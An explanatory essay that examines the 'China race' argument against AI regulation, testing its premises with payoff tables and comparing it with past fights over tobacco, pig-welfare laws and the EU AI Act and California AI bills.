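# The China race argument against AI regulation, and how advocates have met national-security arguments before

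## What is the China race argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

The China race argument, or race argument, is the claim that a country that restrains its artificial intelligence (AI) industry gives a rival, usually China, an advantage. American politicians, officials and technology companies use it to oppose AI rules of every kind, from reporting requirements to bans. Chinese leaders reason similarly about the United States.

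The argument is older than the current debate. In notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and wrote that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese ones. Four years later, an executive of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to a federal privacy bill, saying the country was in a global AI race with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, collected these cases and found that such talk recast AI firms as "strategic national assets" rather than mere sellers of products.

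### Who is involved

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The most important American ones here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they have not consistently taken one side of the race argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), quotes OpenAI warning the White House that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". By September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down.

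Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors these companies use to train their models. They have a direct interest in export controls, which here are chiefly government limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had outsized influence on White House policy on China and AI. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 during a spying scandal that emboldened the China hawks in Congress.

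President Donald Trump has rejected international AI rules, arguing that they could hold the United States back against China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). His adviser David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", makes the argument more fully. The administration is less united on chips. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pressing for tighter controls while other advisers slowed him down.

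Congress could settle most of these questions by statute, but Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes it as divided and inactive on AI. The states can legislate too, so the companies ask Congress for preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. Stricter state laws can stand under a federal floor but not under a ceiling. Advocacy groups now spend money on elections, including Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that supports AI rules. Its board member Chris Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, wants Washington and Beijing to treat safety as a shared priority.

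### The argument at its strongest

Advanced AI may decide which country holds the military and economic upper hand. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Sacks put the United States' lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation. China won't stop because America does. Sacks thinks it "very unlikely to join a global agreement", in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. A rule that binds only American companies would therefore give up the lead without making the world safer, because Chinese developers would build the dangerous systems anyway. Those developers answer to a one-party state whose rules require AI services to respect "core socialist values".

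People who make the race argument need not dismiss the dangers of AI, and some argue that moving fast would help manage them. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could use part of its lead for safety work at the critical moment, he said, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out his case before criticizing it. Trump has offered a cruder version, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help with the risks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

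For the argument to work against a particular rule, four things must be true:

1. The rule slows domestic developers.
2. The rival does not slow as well.
3. The lost time changes who leads.
4. Leading matters more than the harm the rule would prevent.

Abiri uses three premises: that governance slows development enough to matter, that a lead lasts, and that being first improves security on balance. He treats the rival's pace as part of these premises, but it should be a separate one because much of the argument depends on it.

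A unilateral handicap is the disadvantage a country takes on, relative to a rival, when it alone adopts a restraint. In the China race argument, the handicap is that AI rules slow domestic developers. According to Abiri, opponents of the rules say this happens in three ways: compliance work takes money from research, approval takes time, and talent and capital move to places with laxer rules. The last effect is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places without the restriction. All three effects are possible, and their size depends on the rule.

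Beijing can choose to slow China's AI development by regulating it or signing an agreement, but development may also slow without such a choice. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models, reuse efficiencies that American laboratories have already proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. To the extent that they keep up this way, an American slowdown would slow them too.

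A rule would put China ahead only if it delays the United States more than it delays China, and the difference is greater than the current American lead. If that lead is seven months, close to the average that ChinaTalk cites from the research group Epoch, a rule that delays the United States by two months and doesn't affect China reduces it to five. If a rule delays the United States by six months, and China also falls six months behind because it has no new American models to learn from, the lead stays at seven.

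A defender of the argument can answer that a smaller lead is already a loss, since Aschenbrenner wants to use that lead. That is fair, but it is a weaker claim than "China wins", and it depends on how long any lead lasts. If rivals catch up within months whatever Washington does, a month gained through deregulation matters very little, unless the first country to reach some threshold in AI capability can exploit it before the next one gets there. People who expect such a threshold will disagree with people who expect steady catching-up about almost every rule, even when they agree on the size of the gap.

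The last premise holds only if the danger of falling behind exceeds the danger that the rule removes, so showing that China is dangerous is not enough. The dangers a rule removes can also include security harms. A poorly tested model may help an attacker break into American networks, or help a small group make a biological weapon. Rendall and colleagues add that the winner of a race may lose control of what it has built.

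### Which rules does it fit?

Disclosure rules require a developer to report or publish what it knows about its models and their risks. The claim that regulation slows developers down is weakest for these rules, because they take up staff time but a training run can continue while lawyers write the report. Opponents tend to point instead to the combined burden of many such rules. In 2025, OpenAI complained of a "patchwork" of proposed rules that risked "bogging down innovation".

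A rule that requires testing before release delays the product, which loses the developer revenue and users, but it need not delay the next model. For this reason, ChinaTalk distinguishes release delays from limits on the inputs to AI development, and writes that a release delay "doesn't slow how fast capabilities grow". China already has such a testing rule. Abiri reports that Baidu held back ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment.

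Liability rules make a developer pay for damage its product causes. They set no deadline for stopping work, though open-ended liability could persuade a cautious company to shelve a model. Sacks does not treat liability as helping China. In a September 2026 post, he told the frontier developers to stop asking for an approval process that "supersedes product liability" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies*).

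Limits on training, such as caps on computing power or on the use of AI to automate AI research, are different because they are meant to slow development. Their supporters can't deny that effect, so they have to dispute at least one of the other three premises.

A pause is the most far-reaching form of AI regulation. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *The Ming Mistake*, by an eye surgeon who blogs as thelasikdoc, the bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks, and would halt advanced development until a new federal department writes the rules. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the blogger objects that "Beijing does not answer to Congress." That is a serious objection to a pause, but it has little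 force against a disclosure rule, because a report to a regulator gives Beijing hardly anything to exploit.

### How the stakes decide the answer

A simple model from game theory shows what the argument assumes. Suppose the United States and China each choose once whether to restrain their AI industries or race. In each cell below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

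| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In its simplest form, the race argument is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that if China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. In this model, a single-country victory, meaning a restraint won in one country or state while rivals remain free of it, leaves that country with 0.

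The payoff for racing alone could drop from 4 to 2 if leads fade quickly or if the winner might not control what it builds.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, since a country that breaks away from it drops from 3 to 2. Mutual racing is stable too, since a country that stops alone drops from 1 to 0. Each country's better choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the United States puts the chance of Chinese restraint at p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when p exceeds one half. Verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, matters because it can raise p. In the prisoner's dilemma, verification alone would not help, because racing is worth exactly one point more than restraint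 at every value of p.

Finally, let a race between the two be a disaster for both, worth −1 to each.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 3 rather than 2 if China restrains itself, and 0 rather than −1 if China races. Both reductions are necessary for this result. If mutual racing were worth −1 but racing alone were still worth 4, each country would want to race when it expected the other to restrain itself, as in the game of chicken.

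The logic is sound in every table. Only the stakes differ, and they are the stakes as governments perceive them. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, much as some people in the Cold War preferred "dead" to "Red". Such officials consider the outcome scored 0 worse than the one scored −1, so racing is again their better reply to a rival that races.

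The design of a rule can also change the table. A reciprocal rule binds one party only while the other accepts the same rule. A conditional rule starts, tightens or lapses when a stated event occurs. Either can let a country avoid restraining itself alone. An extraterritorial rule binds foreign firms when they sell into or affect the rule-maker's territory, so the rival bears part of the handicap.

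### Why a security claim is hard to answer

Politicians seldom argue over payoffs this calmly. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered an explanation in 1998 with their theory of securitisation. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody successfully frames it as an existential threat requiring extraordinary measures. Once people accept that national survival is at stake, ordinary political bargaining over the issue seems out of place. The theory concerns this change in the politics, and the threat itself may be quite real.

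Treating AI regulation as a matter of national survival shifts the burden of proof. Supporters of an ordinary rule have to show that a harm exists and that the cost of preventing it is reasonable. When the subject is survival, they have to show that the rule will not make the country lose its lead, which nobody can prove in advance. Opponents need only show that it might, which makes leniency "the only patriotic option", in Abiri's phrase.

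The evidence is also hard to inspect. Intelligence agencies hold much of what Washington knows about Chinese capabilities, AI companies hold much of what anyone knows about the American lead, and state legislators cannot check either. ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, so comparing released models probably understates the gap. This secrecy leaves room for threat inflation, meaning claims about a rival's strength or intentions that go beyond the evidence. Rendall and colleagues liken the AI industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

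The race argument can also be used to question the loyalty of people who propose regulation, on the reasoning that anyone who proposes a rule that helps the enemy is helping the enemy too. Asianet Newsable reported that in September 2026 Trump wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, said that only China was happy about it, and told "Traitors" to beware. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the people calling for a slowdown that month.

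Supporters of strict rules also make security claims. Guo and Zhang classify talk of existential risk from AI as a securitising move, and Sanders compares his bill to the laws against building nuclear weapons.

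## Did tobacco and animal agriculture ever face such an argument?

Supporters of AI rules sometimes look to the campaigns against smoking and factory farming for a model. The common objection that those campaigns never had to overcome a national-security argument is nearly right for tobacco but wrong for animal agriculture, because in 2020 the US government used a defence statute to keep slaughterhouses open. In the main disputes over both industries, though, opponents of restraint did not make the race argument's central claim, that restraint would make an enemy stronger.

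### Tobacco: morale, markets and property

The closest thing tobacco had to a military argument concerned soldiers' rations. From the Second World War until 1975, the US armed forces packed cigarettes with field meals because they believed smoking kept up morale. This was a reason to let soldiers smoke, but it had little bearing on civilian smoking laws, and unlike the China race argument, it didn't depend on what a rival country was doing.

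In the 1980s the US government helped American cigarette companies try to enter the markets of Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand, which protected their domestic tobacco monopolies from imports. American trade officials threatened sanctions under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair trade practices. Thailand held out, and the dispute went to a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade.

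Thailand defended its import restrictions as a health measure. The panel ruled against them in 1990 because Thailand could protect health in ways that treated foreign and domestic cigarettes alike, such as advertising bans and warning labels. Thailand had to let American cigarettes in, but it could still discourage smoking.

Philip Morris later used investment treaties, which let foreign companies sue governments before international tribunals. It sued Uruguay over large health warnings and a rule limiting each cigarette brand to one version, and it sued Australia over plain packaging. The tribunal in the Australian case declined to hear the claim in 2015 because it found that the company had restructured itself to gain the treaty's protection when the dispute was already foreseeable. Uruguay won its case in 2016.

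Such suits can frighten a small government out of passing a law, but they threaten its budget rather than its national security. Philip Morris claimed that the rules damaged its brands and investments. It would have made no sense to claim that they helped a hostile power, because smoking less doesn't weaken a country and probably makes its soldiers fitter. If Australians smoke less, fewer of them get lung cancer, however much people smoke in other countries. Smuggling can reduce that benefit, but it can't make the law increase lung cancer.

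### The order that kept meat plants open

Animal agriculture did receive protection under a national-security law. In April 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading among slaughterhouse workers and some states had closed large plants, President Trump issued *Executive Order 13917* (2020). He found that meat and poultry met the criteria of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents emergency powers over the economy. He gave the agriculture secretary authority over food supplies "to promote the national defense" and told him to keep plants operating in line with federal health guidance.

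Trump warned of a food shortage and named no foreign rival. He said that closing one large beef plant could deprive the country of more than 10 million servings in a day.

The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis later cast doubt on the shortage. In *Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!* (2022), it also found that lawyers at Tyson Foods had drafted a proposed order, and that the final version adopted the draft's themes and its use of the Defense Production Act. On April 12, 2020, the chief executive of Smithfield Foods had warned publicly that closing one of its plants was pushing the country "perilously close to the edge" in its meat supply. Three days later, Smithfield asked industry representatives to announce that there was plenty of meat, enough to export. American pork exports that month were higher than in April of any of the three previous years.

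The companies wanted protection from state and local health departments. In the first year of the pandemic, more than 59,000 workers at five large meat companies caught the virus and at least 269 died, according to the subcommittee. The industry's main trade group, the North American Meat Institute, replied that the investigators had used "20/20 hindsight" and cherry-picked data, Voice of America reported. The complaint about hindsight has some merit, since pork and beef production did slow briefly that spring and nobody knew how many plants would close. But it doesn't explain why Smithfield told the public and its foreign customers such different things in the same week.

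The order shows that an industry can gain emergency protection without naming an enemy. Claims about the food supply are also easier to check than claims about Chinese AI, because government statisticians publish figures for frozen meat. They counted 622 million pounds of pork in storage at the end of March 2020.

### Britain's sow-stall ban

Farmers who oppose animal-welfare laws more often argue that production will move abroad. Britain's ban on sow stalls is a good test of this argument because Britain acted years before most of its European competitors. Starting January 1, 1999, Parliament banned sow stalls, which are cages too narrow for a pregnant pig to turn around in, and tethers, which are straps or chains that hold her in place.

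The government had expected little trouble. It introduced the legislation in 1991, gave farmers eight years to adapt and put the total cost at about £9 million, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1999), the record of Parliament. Another minister admitted in Hansard (1998) that officials had not assessed the legislation's effect on competitiveness. He suggested farmers could market their pork on its high welfare standards.

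By the time the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee published *The English pig industry* (2009), the country had about 470,000 breeding sows, 40 percent fewer than the 780,000 or so it had in 1999. British people were eating more pork, but farmers in Denmark and the Netherlands supplied much of the increase, and over half of the pork eaten in the country was imported. A trade magazine estimated that replacing the stalls cost £323 million, about 36 times the government's original figure.

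A parliamentary committee had warned in 1999 that acting ahead of the rest of the European Union (EU) would weaken British farmers, and the 2009 committee concluded that those fears "appear to have been justified". The timing of the decline fits that conclusion, but farmers faced several other problems in the same years. Pig prices slumped worldwide in 1998. Outbreaks of swine fever in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 closed export markets, and feed prices rose to record levels in 2007.

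The committee's figures suggest that the ban accounted for less than a fifth of farmers' losses on pork in 2007, even if BPEX's estimate was right. BPEX, the industry's levy body, claimed that the ban added 6.4 pence per kilogram to the continuing cost of production, which animal-welfare groups disputed. Farmers that year received about £1.10 for a kilogram of pork that cost them £1.44 to produce, a loss of 34 pence. The ban may have done more damage at the start, when farmers had to pay for new buildings just after prices had collapsed.

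Supermarkets could have reduced the harm to farmers. Farmers had invested in new pig housing after retailers promised to insist on stall-free pork, according to the trade magazine Pig World. When the pound rose and Europe had a glut of pig meat, the retailers bought cheaper Dutch, Danish and German pork from farms that still confined their animals.

This is leakage, and it cost both British farmers and pigs. Some of the sows that British farmers gave up were in effect replaced by sows in foreign stalls, which gained nothing from the law. But the ban still did some good. Suppose, pessimistically, that the ban caused the entire decline and that a confined sow abroad replaced every one of the 310,000 sows lost. The 470,000 sows left in Britain would still have been living without stalls or tethers. (Farmers could still use farrowing crates, the cages that hold sows around the time they give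 birth.)

Britain's disadvantage from acting alone was also due to shrink. The trade publication Pig Progress reported in *UK to insist on EU pig welfare equality* that new EU welfare standards would become compulsory in 2013 and that Prime Minister Gordon Brown promised to insist that every member state meet them.

### Proposition 12 and the attempts to override it

California found a better way to deal with imports. In 2018, 63 percent of the state's voters approved Proposition 12, according to Tidgren's *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge*. The law bars businesses from selling whole pork in California if it comes from breeding pigs "confined in a cruel manner", even if the pigs were raised in another state. An Iowa farmer therefore can't keep sows in tight cages and undercut Californian farmers in California, the way Danish farmers could undercut British ones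 in Britain.

Pork producers sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The producers relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly restricting interstate trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), the Court rejected a rule that would automatically strike down state laws for affecting out-of-state business even when they don't discriminate against it.

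Under a sales rule, farmers can still confine sows whose meat they sell outside California, and shoppers in the state pay more. The National Pork Producers Council, the industry's lobby, cites a university study that found prices of the covered products rose nearly 20 percent, according to Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* (2026). Critics call that overstated and point to federal data showing that about 27 percent of producers already comply without major disruption to the market. That reply is weak because the share of producers who comply doesn't measure what shoppers pay.

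After losing in court, the industry asked Congress to preempt state laws. Republicans introduced the Ending Agricultural Trade Suppression Act in 2023, but it stalled. In July 2025, Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa revived the idea as the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from applying their livestock-housing standards to animals raised elsewhere. The House included it in the farm bill, which sets federal farm and food policy, and passed the bill 224 to 200 on April 30, 2026. Coefficient Giving, which funds farm-animal welfare work, warned that the measure would probably also invalidate state and local bans on the sale of foie gras.

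The Senate was less willing. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, who had championed the override since 2023, withdrew his sponsorship in June. The Republican chairman of the agriculture committee, John Boozman, wanted to do something about Proposition 12 but doubted that "there's a single Democrat that would vote for it", according to The New Lede's *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown*. The bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Boozman left the override out of the version his committee sent to the full Senate in September. The House and Senate versions still differed at the end of November, less than three weeks before Congress planned to break for the holidays, Moynihan (2026) reported in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January.

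Some farmers now have a stake in keeping the law. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who co-founded an advocacy group that opposes the override, told Moynihan that he earns about 5 percent more for the hogs he sells in California. Democratic senators argued in a 2025 letter that preemption would hurt farmers who had already paid to comply.

Supporters of the override have used the language of security. They called one 2025 version the Food Security and Farm Protection Act, and the House bill's title is the Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026. In November, Trump urged Republicans to pass a farm bill because "FOOD SECURITY IS NATIONAL SECURITY!" But he was asking to give farmers certainty before the 2027 planting season, and the case for the override is about prices and trade between states. The House provision's stated purpose is to protect "free movement in interstate commerce".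 The American Veterinary Medical Association, which also supports the override, objects that Proposition 12's requirements are "not scientifically based", according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026).

### Losing business and losing power

In both the pork industry's import argument and the race argument, a country restrains its own producers, foreign producers don't follow, and some of the activity moves to them, but the two arguments differ in what happens next.

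Commercial leakage reduces the good a rule does. If a welfare law would spare 100 animals from cages but 40 are replaced by caged animals abroad, it spares a net 60. If all 100 are replaced, the law spares none and costs farmers money. The law can do net harm to animals only if foreign farms treat them worse than domestic farms did before it passed. A legislator who accepts the industry's figures can still reasonably vote for the ban, or extend it to imports as California did.

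The race argument concerns relative power, so a rival's gain is itself a danger to the country that passed the rule. If an AI rule prevents harm worth 100 at home but lets China take the lead, and that exposes Americans to harm worth 300, the rule has made Americans less safe. Opponents of pig-welfare laws could call a ban expensive or futile, but opponents of AI rules can call a rule dangerous even if it works exactly as intended at home.

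Food can also affect national power, because a country that gives up farming depends on others for food, and an enemy could exploit that in a war. This is the most serious version of the food-security argument, but it fits the cases here poorly. The countries that gained most from Britain's ban were Denmark and the Netherlands, both military allies. A government worried about dependence can also stockpile food or buy from several countries, but it has no equally simple remedy if a rival gains a decisive lead in AI. The campaigns against weapons programmes are closer precedents, because the programmes' defenders did argue that restraint would help an enemy.

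Some AI rules nevertheless resemble smoking laws. A ban on selling harmful chatbots to children protects American children whatever Chinese companies sell in China. If the ban covers every chatbot on the American market, foreign firms can't use it to undercut domestic ones there. The race argument applies to such a ban only if it also slows frontier developers.

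## How has the argument been used against particular AI rules?

Technology companies began pointing to China, a rival American legislators already feared, after the Chinese government published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. They used the race argument first against privacy and antitrust rules, then against AI safety laws. By 2025 OpenAI was citing China in every proposal it made to the White House, including some that had little to do with regulation.

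Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim traced this history in a 2026 paper. They found that technology companies, defence contractors and investors had promoted the idea of a race to get different things, among them military contracts, looser rules and controls on chip exports. One of the four drew on the paper for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* in Transformer, an online publication about AI that Hashim edits. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the narrative "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He means the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting world dominance. The claim doesn't extend to ordinary competition in AI, since Beijing announced its own ambitions in the 2017 plan.

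Most of the article's evidence is public statements set beside the speakers' financial interests. This is good evidence of who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but it can't show whether the argument changed a decision.

### Facebook's early use of it

On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. Zuckerberg said companies should explain plainly what they do with data and give users control over it. He also said companies should get special consent for face recognition, but he asked Congress to leave American companies room to innovate in such areas, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

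The AI Now Institute later summarised Zuckerberg's remark as a warning that consent requirements would put American companies behind. The US Senate's record of the hearing shows that the remark was milder. Zuckerberg endorsed consent in the same sentence and was trying to limit a future rule. A few minutes later, asked about Europe's new privacy law, he told Senator Maria Cantwell that Facebook would offer the law's controls worldwide, including those for face recognition, whatever Congress decided. This weakened his case, because a company that feared losing to China over consent rules would be unlikely to volunteer to follow them everywhere.

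In his prepared notes, Zuckerberg warned most bluntly about China when addressing the possibility that Congress might break up Facebook. Yet according to Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*, Facebook had reportedly been developing censorship software in the hope of entering the Chinese market, from which the government had blocked it. Jim Lewis, a former State Department official, doubted that Chinese companies could easily replace American ones abroad. He said in Axios' *Tech giants' new defense* (2018) that they faced "significant obstacles" in the global market, where few people trusted them to keep data from their government.

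Congress did not pass a general privacy law after the hearing. The race argument had little to do with this, since Congress had also failed to pass one in the years before companies began talking about China.

The companies used the argument more when Congress turned to antitrust. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said Americans realised that China's technology companies "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a white paper on the national-security dangers of several antitrust bills. Some of its objections fit the race argument exactly, because two of the bills would have restricted mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Others were ordinary security claims, such as the warning that companies might have to share data with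 foreign firms.

Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The Biden administration had already rejected the reasoning in a July 2021 executive order, writing that the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization", but the bills still failed. Meanwhile, China was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, which made Sandberg's comparison less convincing.

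### Officials who wanted to slow China

Some people who believed in the race wanted more regulation, at least of exports. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

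Several of the people behind those controls came to the subject because they were worried about AI itself. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he worked at the commission. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how policymakers who had been looking for ways to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI shifted their focus to China during 2021 and 2022. Some feared that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, would gain irreversible dominance.

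Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made this case for years. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly, restrict their rivals' supply of chips, and offer a share of the benefits to authoritarian countries that became democracies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that AI will soon be powerful enough to let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale.

These people often had money at stake too. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after he published his warning about China, and by 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. But someone who sincerely expected a race would probably invest in the same things. The officials are harder to dismiss as industry promoters, because export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales and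 Nvidia calls the controls "misguided".

Chip export controls are rules on American companies, so the race argument has helped to pass regulation as well as to oppose it. The controls bear on the argument's second premise, that the rival will not slow down. To the extent that a lack of chips holds China back, the United States can accept more delay at home without falling behind. Someone can therefore cite the race as a reason for chip controls and also support domestic safety rules without contradiction.

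Defence contractors used the China argument more simply, to seek government spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The contractors' arguments may not explain that increase, since a military that really was falling behind would also have asked for more.

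### Europe's start-ups and the AI Act

In the autumn of 2023, the European Parliament and the EU's national governments were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The talks were going reasonably well until November 9, when some governments objected to regulating these models at all. Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early because they had nothing left to discuss.

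The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal mainly to Germany, France and Italy, which it said were under pressure from their national AI companies. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France feared that heavy regulation would put them at a huge disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors.

The three governments soon set out their position in a joint paper. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), it opposed "untested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the codes would have bound only the companies that signed them, with no penalties at first. Companies that built high-risk products on top of the models would have faced stricter rules. Fortune (2023) pointed out that these rules would have covered ChatGPT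 but not GPT-4, the model underneath it.

China played a small part in this dispute. The companies that had left European start-ups behind in computing power, funding and talent were from the United States, an ally. The concern was that Europe might lose an industry, and with it some independence from foreign suppliers. That was closer to the British pig farmers' complaint than to a warning about national survival.

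The argument had a weakness even as a complaint about business, because the AI Act also applies to foreign companies. OpenAI has to meet the same duties as Mistral when it offers a model in Europe. A start-up could still suffer more, because a compliance department costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. That is a reason to exempt or help small companies, but the three governments also proposed to release the largest American developers from binding duties.

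Germany, France and Italy got part of what they wanted. TIME reported that negotiators met on November 21 to discuss a proposal that was a setback for Parliament, which had largely favoured stricter rules for every foundation model. The December deal still put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most capable models.

The suddenness of the three governments' reversal suggests that the companies' lobbying changed policy. But the governments might have changed course without any argument about China or other foreign competitors, because they had favourite companies with well-connected lobbyists. Germany's government already strongly supported Aleph Alpha, which had money from large German companies such as SAP and Bosch. Mistral's lobbying was handled by a co-founder, Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister.

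### California's safety-testing bill

American executives were meanwhile citing China as an example to avoid. At one of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia AI told senators to avoid "adopting regulations that China has put in place". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, quotes him. He was saying that strict regulation is what authoritarian governments do. That is hard to reconcile with the race argument, because if China regulates AI so heavily that Americans should be wary of copying it, then China is restraining its own developers.

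The same study found that industry witnesses, including Sam Altman on behalf of OpenAI, tied national competition to the fortunes of small businesses. The study calls this contradictory, because the largest companies buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders.

Both themes came up in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that asked Californians to contact their state assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

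Opponents also argued that the bill would be expensive to comply with, that it would scare investors away from start-ups, and that developers who publish their models openly could not control what other people later did with them. The website was aimed at legislators, but the Assembly passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The veto is weak evidence of the race argument's influence because all of these arguments supported a veto. A governor of California also had reason to worry that AI companies would move to Texas, a form of leakage unrelated to China. One rough way to judge the race argument's importance is to imagine the campaign without it. Start-up investors and open-model developers would still have had their own complaints and would still have lobbied. Without those complaints, opponents would have had to show that safety tests for a few very rich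 companies would put China ahead, which is difficult because a testing rule need not delay work on the next model. The China warning probably added urgency to existing opposition.

Strong evidence that the China argument was decisive would be a legislator or governor who considered the other objections manageable but changed sides because of China. Public statements alone seldom provide such evidence, because politicians who reject a bill for several reasons rarely rank them.

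### Advertisements and wish lists in 2025

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War." A code at the bottom linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, made the argument to voters through Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race, urging Americans to "protect America's competitive edge". Its targets included state AI laws, which Congress considered suspending that year. The group's chief executive said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead.

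His complaint combines two objections. One is that 50 states have 50 different rules, which Congress could fix by replacing them with one federal law as strict as the strictest state's. The other is that any strict rule helps China, and that objection would apply equally to the federal law. An advertiser has no reason to separate the two, because "patchwork" appeals to people who want consistent regulation and the warning about China appeals to people who want very little regulation.

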